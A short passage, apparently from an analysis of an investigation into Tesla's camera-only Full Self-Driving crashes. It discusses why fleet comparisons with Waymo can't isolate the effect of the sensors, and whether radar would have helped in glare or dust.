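Even a reliable rate wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their software, their routes and the absence of a driver, and no fleet differs from Tesla's only in its sensors. The closest substitute would be Tesla's own tests from before and after it removed radar. The letter includes requests for these tests and for comparisons between configurations. The results would be informative only if both versions had received the same software development effort and were tested on the same scenes.

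The investigation can establish whether FSD detects that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time, but not how many of the nine crashes a second sensor would have prevented. Radar might have detected the vehicles ahead through glare or dust, but the camera-radar detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested generally discard radar points that match nothing in the image.
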